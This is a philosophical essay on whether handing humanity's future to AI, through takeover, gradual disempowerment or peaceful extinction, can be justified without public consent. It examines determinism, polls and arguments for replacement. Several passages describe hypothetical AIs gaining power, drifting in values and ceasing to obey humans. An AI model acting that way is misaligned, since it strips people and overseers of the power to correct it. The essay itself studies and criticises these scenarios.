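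He is one anonymous man, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. But Teslo had already met many people there who saw a "handover", in which humanity gives a benevolent AI control of its future, as one of the better outcomes, though far fewer who welcomed human extinction.

### The dispute of November 2026

That month the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed among themselves that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical"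 decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, without naming Anthropic, that people should not accept handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

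On the day the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He complained that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

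Amodei's distinction between completing a task and governing is clear when an AI only drives an ambulance, or when it decides which towns get ambulances. It is less clear when an AI answers emergency calls, because it also decides who waits. A council might hand over the calls one year, the staff rosters the next and the budget the year after. Each handover would look like delegating a task, but by the end the AI would be running the service.

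Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, that Amodei supports handover. Whatever Amodei privately believes, his public statements matter for the consent objection, as do those of Altman and Wang. All three said that people should keep control, and nobody in the remarks that Mills and Castro report argues that humanity never agreed to agriculture either. The three executives therefore seem to accept the principle behind the objection.

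Accepting a principle does not give the public a way to refuse a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most leaders of AI companies know how unwanted a handover is but have no better solution. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, people can only refuse a handover before anyone builds superintelligence, because afterwards every other option is at least as bad.

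### Why foresight matters more than intent

Some people intend AI succession, whereas nobody intended the spread of farming, but this difference does not seem to matter for consent. A woman whose cottage is flooded by a new reservoir has not agreed to lose it, whether the engineers flooded her valley on purpose or by mistake.

A smaller case shows what difference foresight makes. Three guests at a dinner each give the people beside them a dangerous infection. The first does not know he is ill. The second suspects he is but comes anyway because he has been looking forward to it. The third comes in order to infect everyone. None of the people they infected agreed to this. The first guest did not know there was anything to ask them about, but the second could have telephoned beforehand and let them decide. Although the third is the worst person of the three, he had no better opportunity to ask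 than the second.

The first farmers were like the first guest, but many AI developers are at least like the second, since they discuss the danger before they impose it. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Developers also foresee milder outcomes. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to make nearly everyone on Earth permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare. He said people should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI, but that he lives in a bubble and won't meet them.

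A developer who hopes AI will remain a tool, but sees a 10% chance that it will replace humanity, therefore has much the same duty to ask people's permission as one who wants replacement. Intent still matters, because someone who wants replacement will try again if the first attempt fails. They also won't count humanity's disappearance as a harm, which gives the people who might disappear more reason to insist on deciding for themselves.

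The people planning a handover to AI should describe it and then ask for consent, even though forecasts about AI are often vague. Nobody can give informed consent to something that nobody can describe, and Teslo found it hard to get a concrete account of what handover would look like in practice. Producing that account is the planners' job, just as a builder has to produce drawings before he gets planning permission. The description of a gamble can be quite short. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation kills one person in ten without knowing how this patient would die.

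One defence of developing AI without asking the public is that people have long invented things this way. Sigal Samuel considers this defence in the October 2024 Vox article about consent to AI. A few individuals decided on the printing press, the telegraph, electricity and the internet, but Samuel replies that consulting large numbers of people was hard before mass communication existed. Samuel adds that these inventions did not threaten to wipe out humanity or make it subservient to another species. Where people have seen a danger on that scale, they have at least attempted global oversight, as in the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons.

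Poor communication is a good explanation for why the public wasn't consulted about printing, but a bad one for the internet, which arrived when most Americans had telephones and pollsters called them every week. But in 1990 nobody had a good description of what the internet would do. Consulting the public about a technology requires both foresight and a means of asking, and AI developers have more of each than most earlier inventors had.

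### The argument that nobody is steering

The second part of the proposed difference, that developers could act otherwise, is also open to challenge. Matthew Barnett has helped to write the best-known attack on it. With Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil he founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives, not choices, fix which technologies arrive and roughly when. Their argument has four steps:

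1. Inventors find technologies soon after they become possible, and if one inventor does not, another will.
2. Societies cannot permanently give up a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages.
3. AI that can do every job would bring such advantages.
4. Therefore somebody will build it, and everyone else can only choose whether to help or to wait.

Most of their evidence for the first step comes from cases where people independently invented the same thing. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. When the Spanish met the Aztecs after more than 10,000 years of separate history, both civilizations had irrigated fields, money, tax officials and professional armies.

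For the second step, Barnett and colleagues set aside nuclear power, which countries can restrict fairly painlessly because they can burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. A US attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they argue that cloning would take decades to give anyone an edge. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which barriers can delay but not stop. Because they also expect full automation to bring cures and great wealth, they conclude that people should hurry it along.

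The essay is about jobs and does not propose that AI should replace humanity. But if its argument works, it should also apply to AI systems powerful enough to take over. Nobody could then blame developers for choosing succession, because it would not have been their choice.

Repeated invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had been too ill to file in February 1876, Gray would probably have got the patent. But this does not show that a country that had voted against telephones would have got them anyway. The list of inventions also leaves out every machine that people could have built but never did, because those machines have no inventors or filing dates.

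Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that separate civilizations all arrived at. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow. He also objects that determinism can't be disproved, because a determinist can say of any technology people have declined to build that it offered no decisive advantage, or that they will build it eventually.

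Drago argues that people have often steered technology. Governments subsidized solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose wealthy donors expected no return, and he thinks choices like theirs brought advanced AI decades closer. These examples show that people can speed up a technology, but not that they can hold one back. The evidence that restraint can work comes mostly from cases like genetic engineering, where people had less to gain by defying the limits.

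The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a different objection. He accepted that humanity does not yet act as a single, well-coordinated agent, but thought this could change, and that a civilization acting deliberately could choose among technologies. He also suspected that people who stake their careers and fortunes on making human labour worthless will work hard not to see a choice. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which he also wrote, proposes that the idea of inevitable replacement spreads well because it relieves the discomfort of thinking about AI's risks. That may explain why people believe replacement is inevitable, but it does not show that they are wrong.

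Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. In a bank run, for example, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and the bank fails, although it would have survived if they had expected it to. In October 2026 Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, lectured at Harvard on what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they find the outcome inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, warns that once people accept that human-level AI is inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

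### Whether inevitability would excuse the people who hurry

Even if succession were inevitable, that would not automatically excuse the people who brought it on sooner. A nurse may not smother an old man with a failing heart, even if he is certain to die within the year.

Drago finds it suspicious that Mechanize recruits, since people who really believe their cause is inevitable don't need to work for it. Mechanize's essay does end with an advertisement for software engineers. But it claims that the outcome is fixed, not the date, and someone can consistently believe that an outcome is inevitable and want it to happen sooner.

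People who give this answer can take credit for earlier cures only if their work changes when full automation arrives. In that case, they are also responsible for whatever the earlier date does to everybody else. In the worst case, hurrying by one year a change that killed everyone would take a year of life from each of eight billion people, which is as many years as 200 million people would lose by dying 40 years early. Barnett and colleagues do not expect this, and if automation goes as well as they hope, an earlier date would save many lives. Their case for hurrying therefore depends on how well automation goes, and the claim that it is inevitable adds little support.

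"If we don't build it, someone worse will" is a better excuse. The man whom Teslo met might say that his being there makes the outcome a little safer. That could justify working on AI to make it safer, but not to make it come sooner.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that societies may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they cannot forgo it. The consent objection therefore still applies in a weaker form. A referendum or a citizens' assembly takes months, and a delay of that length could give the public a say on the date and the terms.

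### Whether succession could be voluntary

Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who thinks people could regard AIs as their offspring, gives his own argument that succession is inevitable. In the interview with Patel, he reasoned that no government or organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AIs or AI-enhanced humans. The first premise is a fact about present politics, and it is the one Kulveit thinks could change.

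Sutton said he was open to change because he thinks humanity's record is pretty bad. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. He said a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly, but should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

The Bolsheviks fit the AI case better than Patel had time to explain. They described the society they wanted in advance and believed history was leading to it. They won about a quarter of the vote for Russia's Constituent Assembly in November 1917, then shut the assembly down in January after a single sitting. People who are sure they know where history is going may see little point in accepting a vote about it.

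Sutton said in an interview that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because a change is voluntary only if people can decline it. He may have meant that each person could decline to take part, but someone who refused to use AI would still be subject to the AIs' decisions about land, water and electricity.

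In reply to Kulveit, Barnett distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from a peaceful kind, in which humans willingly transfer it through legal and economic processes. He considers the violent kind morally bad and the peaceful kind probably good or at least neutral, and he hopes his work will help bring the peaceful kind about. In the peaceful transfer he describes, AIs would gain legal rights, trade with people and take jobs running society. Humans would live on investments, welfare, help from relatives and the few jobs for which customers prefer a person.

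This partly answers the consent objection, because every transfer would have a willing giver. But many willing transfers can produce a result nobody agreed to. Suppose AIs begin with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while human wealth grows by 5%. AIs would own about 4% after 10 years, 13% after 20 and more than half after 35. Humans would be more than five times as rich as at the start, and each of them might have gained from every deal they made. Yet nobody making those deals would have been asked whether AIs should own most of the world. Someone born in the twentieth year would have grown up with the arrangement, and someone who never traded with an AI would have lost as large a share of power as everyone else.

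Barnett's own best guess about how AI could go wrong also starts peacefully. In a comment he wrote about two years before the exchange, humans retire because their labour is worth little, and cede power to AIs while keeping their official titles. At first almost all the AIs are content to work for them, but the AIs' values drift and at some point they stop listening to humans. By then, people who agreed to the first stage cannot withdraw, even though they would not have agreed to this outcome.

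Barnett's peaceful route includes a point at which the public could decide. AIs cannot own property or sign contracts in their own name until a legislature or a court lets them. If voters debated a law granting those rights, knowing where it might lead, and passed it, they would have authorized the transfer, at least in their country. In the survey Teslo reports, 72% of Americans opposed giving AI legal rights.

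### What people say when asked

In October 2025, leading AI scientists were among those who signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Like the 2015 summit on gene editing, the statement made public agreement a condition without specifying how to measure it.

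Opinion polls give a rough first indication of what people want. In the most relevant one, which Teslo reports, the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults in November 2026 about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Of the respondents, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Some 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. In a random sample of that size, chance alone would usually move such figures by only about two percentage points.

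Question wording can change poll results much more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which seems to contradict the result about the button. Perhaps some people who prefer a slower pace would push a stop button if their only other choice were to leave it alone. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five differently worded national polls from 2026 and found that 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The exact share is uncertain, but all five polls found a majority.

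Critics have objected to similar questions in the same pollster's earlier work. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked whether AI that surpassed human intelligence would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people", and 17% said beneficial while 69% said harmful. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the think tank ITIF, objects that the pollster led with the 69%, although Americans were almost evenly split on AI's future in general, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. It also calls the question about superintelligence a science-fiction hypothetical, and criticizes the pollster for showing people a political advertisement with a baseless figure about job losses. The complaint about the advertisement is fair, since false information undermines both consent and refusal. The complaint about hypotheticals is weaker, because anyone who asks permission in advance has to ask about something that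 has not happened yet.

Some people want AI in charge. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*, a November 2025 survey of likely voters under 40, found that 41% would let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. Men were more willing than women (46% to 37%). But even among these young voters, 56% opposed letting AI control the world's largest militaries. Their opinions may shift as they grow older and AI improves.

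Using AI doesn't seem to make people want it to rule them, either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, yet they still prefer humans to make consequential decisions.

Many respondents may not know enough about AI for their answers to count as informed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the superintelligence statement, found that most American adults claimed at least a basic understanding of AI but few had advanced knowledge. It also found that the reasons against advanced AI they rated highest concerned human extinction, enfeeblement and the concentration of power, so they seemed to understand what was at stake. Someone who thinks better-informed people would agree to succession could test this by informing some respondents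 and asking them again.

All these surveys covered Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity, and people elsewhere might be more or less willing. Asking 2,000 people in each of 190 countries would cost $7.6 million at a guessed price of $20 an interview, a small sum for companies that spend billions of dollars on computers.

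## Irreversibility, scale and the end of the people affected

A poll can show what people want now, but people change their minds. Voters who approve an airport and come to hate the noise can vote for a ban on night flights. People who had agreed to AI succession might or might not be able to do something similar, depending on the grade of succession. The three remaining differences between AI succession and earlier changes (irreversibility, scale and the end of the affected population) all concern what people could still do afterwards.

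### Two ways in which a change can be irreversible

Barnett is right that every action is in some sense irreversible, but the word can mean either that a loss cannot be undone or that someone has lost the power to correct what happens later. A man who loses a leg in a car crash can never get it back, but he can sue the driver, learn to use an artificial leg and move to a flat without stairs. If he signs an irrevocable document giving a stranger control of his money, his home and his medical care, he may lose nothing that day, but he cannot stop the stranger from selling the house next year.

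Farming was irreversible, but it left people able to change other parts of their lives. After some centuries most farmers could not return to foraging without going hungry. They could still change their crops or overthrow a king, and their descendants eventually abolished slavery.

The power to correct mistakes is valuable even to a society that makes few of them. Suppose a society has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in each decade. If it always corrects the mistake within ten years, it lives with one about a tenth of the time. If it can never correct any, the chance that it is living with at least one is 65% after a century (1 − 0.9^10) and 88% after two. This is true even if the mistakes are no worse than the ones people make today. So even if handing power to AI would improve things at first, people could still have a strong reason to refuse.

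If AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the outcome. Disempowerment is less clear-cut. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or cripple civilization, counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans lose both meaningful influence over civilization and every realistic means of regaining it. A government that lets an AI plan its train timetables has not lost power if ministers can take the job back. But humans could remain numerous and prosperous, and keep their official titles, long after losing the ability to regain control.

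A peaceful dying-out would be easy to reverse for most of its course. Even if every country had South Korea's birth rate, it would take about fifteen generations, or 450 years, for a population of eight billion to shrink to a generation of fewer than 1,000. Until then people could decide to have more children, provided they still had the land and energy to raise them, but they might lose power along the way.

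### How people could lose power without anybody seizing it

People have leverage over governments, as British workers had over their employers. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so they have a reason to treat people tolerably well even if they care nothing for them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI could weaken both kinds of leverage step by step, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

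Companies might replace workers with AI systems that are cheaper and better, and their rivals would then have to follow. As wages shrank, the government would come to rely on taxes from companies that employ hardly anyone. It would have less to fear from a strike, and it could police protests with machines that would fire on a crowd if ordered to. Meanwhile, AI systems would produce most of what people read and watch, and so influence what they want. Each loss of human influence would make the others more likely. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, while AI systems wrote articles defending those laws.

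Oil provides some evidence, since a government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing oil revenue did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments may therefore go on serving people whose taxes they don't need, at least where those people already had power. But Norway still needs human soldiers, teachers and nurses, and AI might replace them too.

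*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the theory, objects that people who lose their wages can still own things. AI systems could invest people's savings for them, and governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50%. On this view, power would pass to a few rich or well-placed humans, not to AIs. Presidents and company bosses would see that they were losing control, especially if they had truthful AI advisers, and they are few enough to agree on a remedy. According to the notes, everyone might still lose power if AIs did not reliably do what people wanted. If AIs did, the notes' guess is that this outcome would be about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among humans.

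The point about ownership holds only if governments keep enforcing property rights. A woman who loses her savings today can earn a wage. If nobody needed her work, she would depend entirely on a government that didn't need her either. Formal authority can also outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. Earlier kings resisted losing that power, and Charles I was executed and James II deposed. Today's rulers might resist too.

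Even if the notes are right, most people lose power. A world run by a few hundred billionaires would not be AI succession, but the other eight billion people would not have agreed to it either.

The notes also recommend dealing with these problems as they emerge, since a slow process gives people time to understand it. That is reasonable advice for the early stages, but later it assumes that people still have the power they risk losing. The notes add that AIs that reliably served human interests might govern better than humans, who are often selfish and incompetent. This is a good reason to delegate decisions to AIs, but not to do so irrevocably.

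In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up human decline but none that slows it, as if people would do nothing in response. Jedlička expects organized resistance, citing the Luddites and the Swing rioters, and notes that the workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. In 2023, for example, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. But their strike worked because the studios still needed them. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, before employers and governments can manage without the people who resist.

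*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI systems should act through a special kind of company, offers a legal reply. It points out that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Votes still give people some power, though less when they have nothing else to bargain with. The mill children of 1833 could not vote and had little power to strike, yet Parliament shortened their hours. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for humans to lose power, but it is much less certain that they could never recover it.

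### A power that humanity has hardly used

Even if Garfinkel is right that no generation has steered the long-run future, replacing humanity with AI could destroy humanity's potential to do so. How much humanity would lose depends on how likely it was to use this potential. Its record so far is poor but not hopeless. Every country has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Substitutes were fairly cheap, so the protocol is only weak evidence that countries could agree to restrict something as valuable as AI. But it shows that humanity can sometimes notice a danger and act on it as a species, which no society of foragers could have done.

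Using this potential to make some arrangements permanent, as Garfinkel suggested, would prevent later generations from correcting them. If people living in 2040 made the world's laws permanent, people born in 2140 would have no more power to change them than they would have under AI rule. An objector who cares about the power of correction should therefore want to pass it on rather than use it once on everyone else's behalf.

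### Why it matters that nobody is left outside

Earlier changes usually did not reach everyone. Foragers in Denmark lived near farmers for a thousand years without taking up farming, and many Amish families keep the internet out of their homes. Such people preserve skills that everyone else has lost and show that another way of life is possible. Outsiders can also sometimes help the victims of a change. The enslavement of the Moriori on the Chatham Islands ended only after a colonial magistrate ordered their release in 1863. The order came shamefully late, but he could give it because the conquerors did not rule everywhere.

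The number of people affected, by itself, only weakly distinguishes replacing humanity from past technological changes. Killing a million people is far worse than killing one because it wrongs a million people, but each victim's complaint is no stronger than a single victim's would be, since each had the same right to refuse. A change also doesn't need everyone's permission simply because it affects everyone. Adding a leap second to the world's clocks, for example, affects eight billion people without wronging any of them.

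In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. He was thinking mainly of the people who might live later. The surviving 1%, who today would number about 80 million, roughly the population of Germany, would also matter because they could start again and resolve never to build such weapons.

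Burning fossil fuels has already imposed a change that nobody can escape, as AI succession would. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a herder in Mongolia who has never owned a car cannot refuse the warmer climate. But governments can still cut emissions or build sea walls. Scale matters most when a change also removes people's ability to correct it, because nobody anywhere could then repair it.

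If AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left outside the affected group, but disempowerment might be less complete. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ so much, and criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming much the same rollout everywhere. Some country might therefore keep humans in charge. But it would have to stay independent of AI-run countries with larger economies and better weapons, and distance might not protect it, just as the ocean did not protect the Moriori.

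A voluntary dying-out would be the hardest to complete. The Amish population has been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, a community of 10,000 would reach eight billion in about 400 years. Humanity would die out only if practically every group gave up having children, or if somebody stopped the groups that wanted to continue.

### Whether later approval excuses a change

A defender of the precedent argument could appeal to how people feel about farming now:

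1. People who live with the results of farming approve of it.
2. If people who live with the results of a change approve of it, their approval excuses the fact that nobody agreed to it beforehand.
3. Those who live with the results of AI succession may approve of it too.
4. Therefore their approval may excuse AI succession.

Such later approval, or retrospective endorsement, does count for something in ordinary life. If a man drags a drunken friend out of a lake despite his protests, and the friend thanks him the next morning, the thanks matter because they come from the person he overruled, who could have complained instead.

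Approval of farming is different, because the people who approve of it would not exist without it. Parfit pointed out that each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. He asked how many of his readers would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. If nobody had invented farming, surely none of them would have been born. This leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. A choice can shape the lives of future people without making any of them better or worse off, since they would not have existed if people had chosen differently.

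Anyone who is glad to be alive therefore has some reason to be glad of farming, and the same reason to be glad of the Black Death, which also changed who met whom. R. Jay Wallace, in *The View from Here* (2013), argues that people's attachment to their own lives can commit them to affirming the terrible events that made those lives possible. If he is right, being glad of those events doesn't show whether anyone was entitled to cause them. Premise 2 would excuse any massacre old enough to have shaped the ancestry of everyone now living.

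The non-identity problem also weakens one complaint against farming. A woman with stunted growth, born 2,000 years after her ancestors took up farming, would not have existed if they had kept foraging. If her life was worth living, they did not make her worse off. People who were already alive, such as a forager who lost his fishing grounds to settlers, had a much stronger complaint. AI succession could affect all eight billion people who are already alive.

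Asking survivors also gives a biased sample. Suppose a change benefits 300 of the 1,000 people in a village and ruins the other 700, who die without children. A century later every villager descends from someone who benefited, and a survey might find complete approval of something that 70% of the original villagers would have rejected. The spread of farming into Britain and Denmark could have been like this, because the local foragers left few descendants.

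AI successors might approve of their own arrival just as strongly, because they would owe their existence to it and their makers could have trained them to be grateful. Contented AIs could follow either a massacre or a peaceful handover, so their contentment could not show that either was permissible.

Human approval would be better evidence in the case of disempowerment, because people who remembered governing themselves could compare the two arrangements. If most of them still preferred AI rule after twenty years and could end it, that would be a genuine endorsement. Their preference would carry less weight if they could not end it, since people often come to accept what they cannot change.

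### Whether extinction is bad in itself

Human extinction would leave no humans to approve it afterward, so any agreement would have to come first. This makes consent more urgent than it was for industrialization or the internet. But philosophers disagree about whether human extinction would be bad apart from its effects on the people alive at the time.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017) that causing human extinction would be wrong only because of its effects on existing people, who might die early or painfully, or live in despair. On her account, the billions who would otherwise have been born later have no complaint, because they will never exist. This fits the consent objection closely, since developers could ask everyone whose interests count. The account's main weakness is that it implies there is nothing wrong with ending humanity, and everything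 humanity has made, if no living person minds.

Samuel Scheffler thinks living people have more at stake in humanity's survival than they realize. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he imagined a world in which everyone lives out a natural life but no more children are born. He predicted that many people would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher might see little point in looking for a cure that was fifty years away, and a historian might not bother to finish her book. If so, people need others to come after them in order to lead worthwhile lives now. In a reply in the same book, Susan Wolf suggested that people might get over their despair and find that caring for one another was reason enough to go on.

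Those who come after us may not need to be human. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings with some human-like qualities could provide the continuing "collective afterlife" that Scheffler thinks people need. That might satisfy the historian if AIs would read her book, but it would do less for the cancer researcher, since AIs don't get cancer.

Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that people who recognize this have reason to make sure it survives, however its end would make them feel. It is hard to say what this value consists of. If it lies in making art and caring about right and wrong, AIs might do both, and if it lies in simply being human, a sceptic can ask why that should matter to anyone who isn't. Frick's defenders can reply that people value particular things as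 well as their qualities, which is why a museum would not burn a Rembrandt in exchange for two better paintings.

### The case for replacement by happier beings

Some writers think that the exchange would be worth making. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on one recent proposal, traces the idea that AI replacements could be desirable to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, sets out an unusually careful argument for it:

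1. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this costs them comparatively little, even if it changes who will exist.
2. People will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and use fewer resources.
3. Resources are limited, so those that go to humans cannot go to these beings.
4. Therefore, once such beings are possible, people should bring humanity to an end and leave the resources to them.

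Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious, fall in love and write novels, and that designers could spare them ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires. He thinks improving humans would be harder because nobody designed the human body to be easy to fix, and improved humans would still need a lot of food and space. He answers people who think hardship gives life depth by saying that designers could include whatever hardships were good for the artificial beings, and that it would be strange if humans already had exactly the right amount.

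The first premise is crucial, and Shiller supports it with a case that most people accept. It would be wrong to get rich by wrecking the climate, even if the people who later suffered would never have existed otherwise. The polluters would not have made those people worse off, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, people who kept the Earth for humans when happier beings could have had it would be making the same sort of choice.

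Another explanation of what the polluters do wrong is that a child born in a poisoned valley has a claim to clean water, whoever she turns out to be, and the polluters have made that claim impossible to meet. A child with a reasonably good life has no similar complaint that a happier being could have existed instead. On this view, people owe future generations decent lives, but not the best lives possible. Shiller anticipates something like this view and warns that if harms to future people counted and benefits did not, almost every major policy would be forbidden, because almost every one eventually harms somebody. But someone can give benefits some weight without thinking that they require humanity to disappear.

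Shiller's first premise also has an ugly consequence when applied to humans. Suppose that people on a poor island lead good lives, but that mainlanders, who are healthier and more cheerful, lead much better ones. If the islanders stopped having children, mainlanders could eventually settle the island, and future generations would be happier. The premise implies that the islanders ought to do this, which hardly anyone would accept. Shiller might answer that artificial beings would be better off by a far wider margin, or that giving up children would be too great a sacrifice for the islanders. The second answer would also apply to everyone else who wants children.

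Even if the argument succeeds, it does not entitle AI developers to go ahead. It gives people a reason to agree to succession but leaves them free to refuse, and Shiller says explicitly that it would not justify forcing replacement on them. He wants nobody to die by suicide and would not bar anyone from having children. Humanity would die out gradually, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He also suggests that people could keep a few small human communities going for diversity.

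### If everyone agreed to let humanity end

Suppose every living person agreed to let humanity die out peacefully. Nobody would have any more children, nobody would die early, and AIs would look after the last humans in comfort. Such an agreement is very unlikely, but imagining it helps test whether the consent objection covers everything people fear about AI succession.

Not everyone could agree to the plan at the outset, since more than 600 million people are under the age of five, but they would have time to object later. If births stopped tomorrow, today's babies would become adults in eighteen years, and many of the women could have children for roughly another twenty-five. The plan would respect their consent if today's adults and the AIs left them free to abandon it. The more gradual extinction that Shiller describes would need fresh agreement from each generation, because people who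 voted for it in 2030 could not bind a woman born in 2130 who wanted a large family.

The agreement might also be less free than it looked. When a man makes a large and puzzling gift to someone he trusts and depends on, such as his only carer, English courts can cancel it unless the recipient shows that the giver decided freely. People who relied on AIs for their news, advice and company, and then left them the whole world, would be in a similar position. They might have decided freely, but it would be hard to tell.

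If the agreement passed these tests, no living person could complain about a lack of consent, and people who never come to exist could not complain at all. Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argue in "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past" (2020) that even a unanimous decision would wrong the dead. Earlier generations gave up comfort, and sometimes their lives, for the good of future generations, and deciding to have none would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

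But people usually owe little for gifts they never asked for, and the dead wanted many things that nobody should give them. Some soldiers died for empires that their grandchildren were right to dissolve. Kaczmarek and Beard could answer that the grandchildren still enjoyed other achievements of earlier generations, whereas extinction would leave no human to enjoy any of them. That would make extinction a graver kind of ingratitude, but it still would not be a failure to obtain consent.

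Therefore, if the agreement is informed and free, and people can withdraw it for as long as withdrawing would make a difference, no objection based on consent remains. Someone who still thought humanity should continue would have to appeal to a debt to the dead, or to Frick's claim that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. She would not need to convince everybody, because a few thousand people who changed their minds in time could continue humanity by having children.
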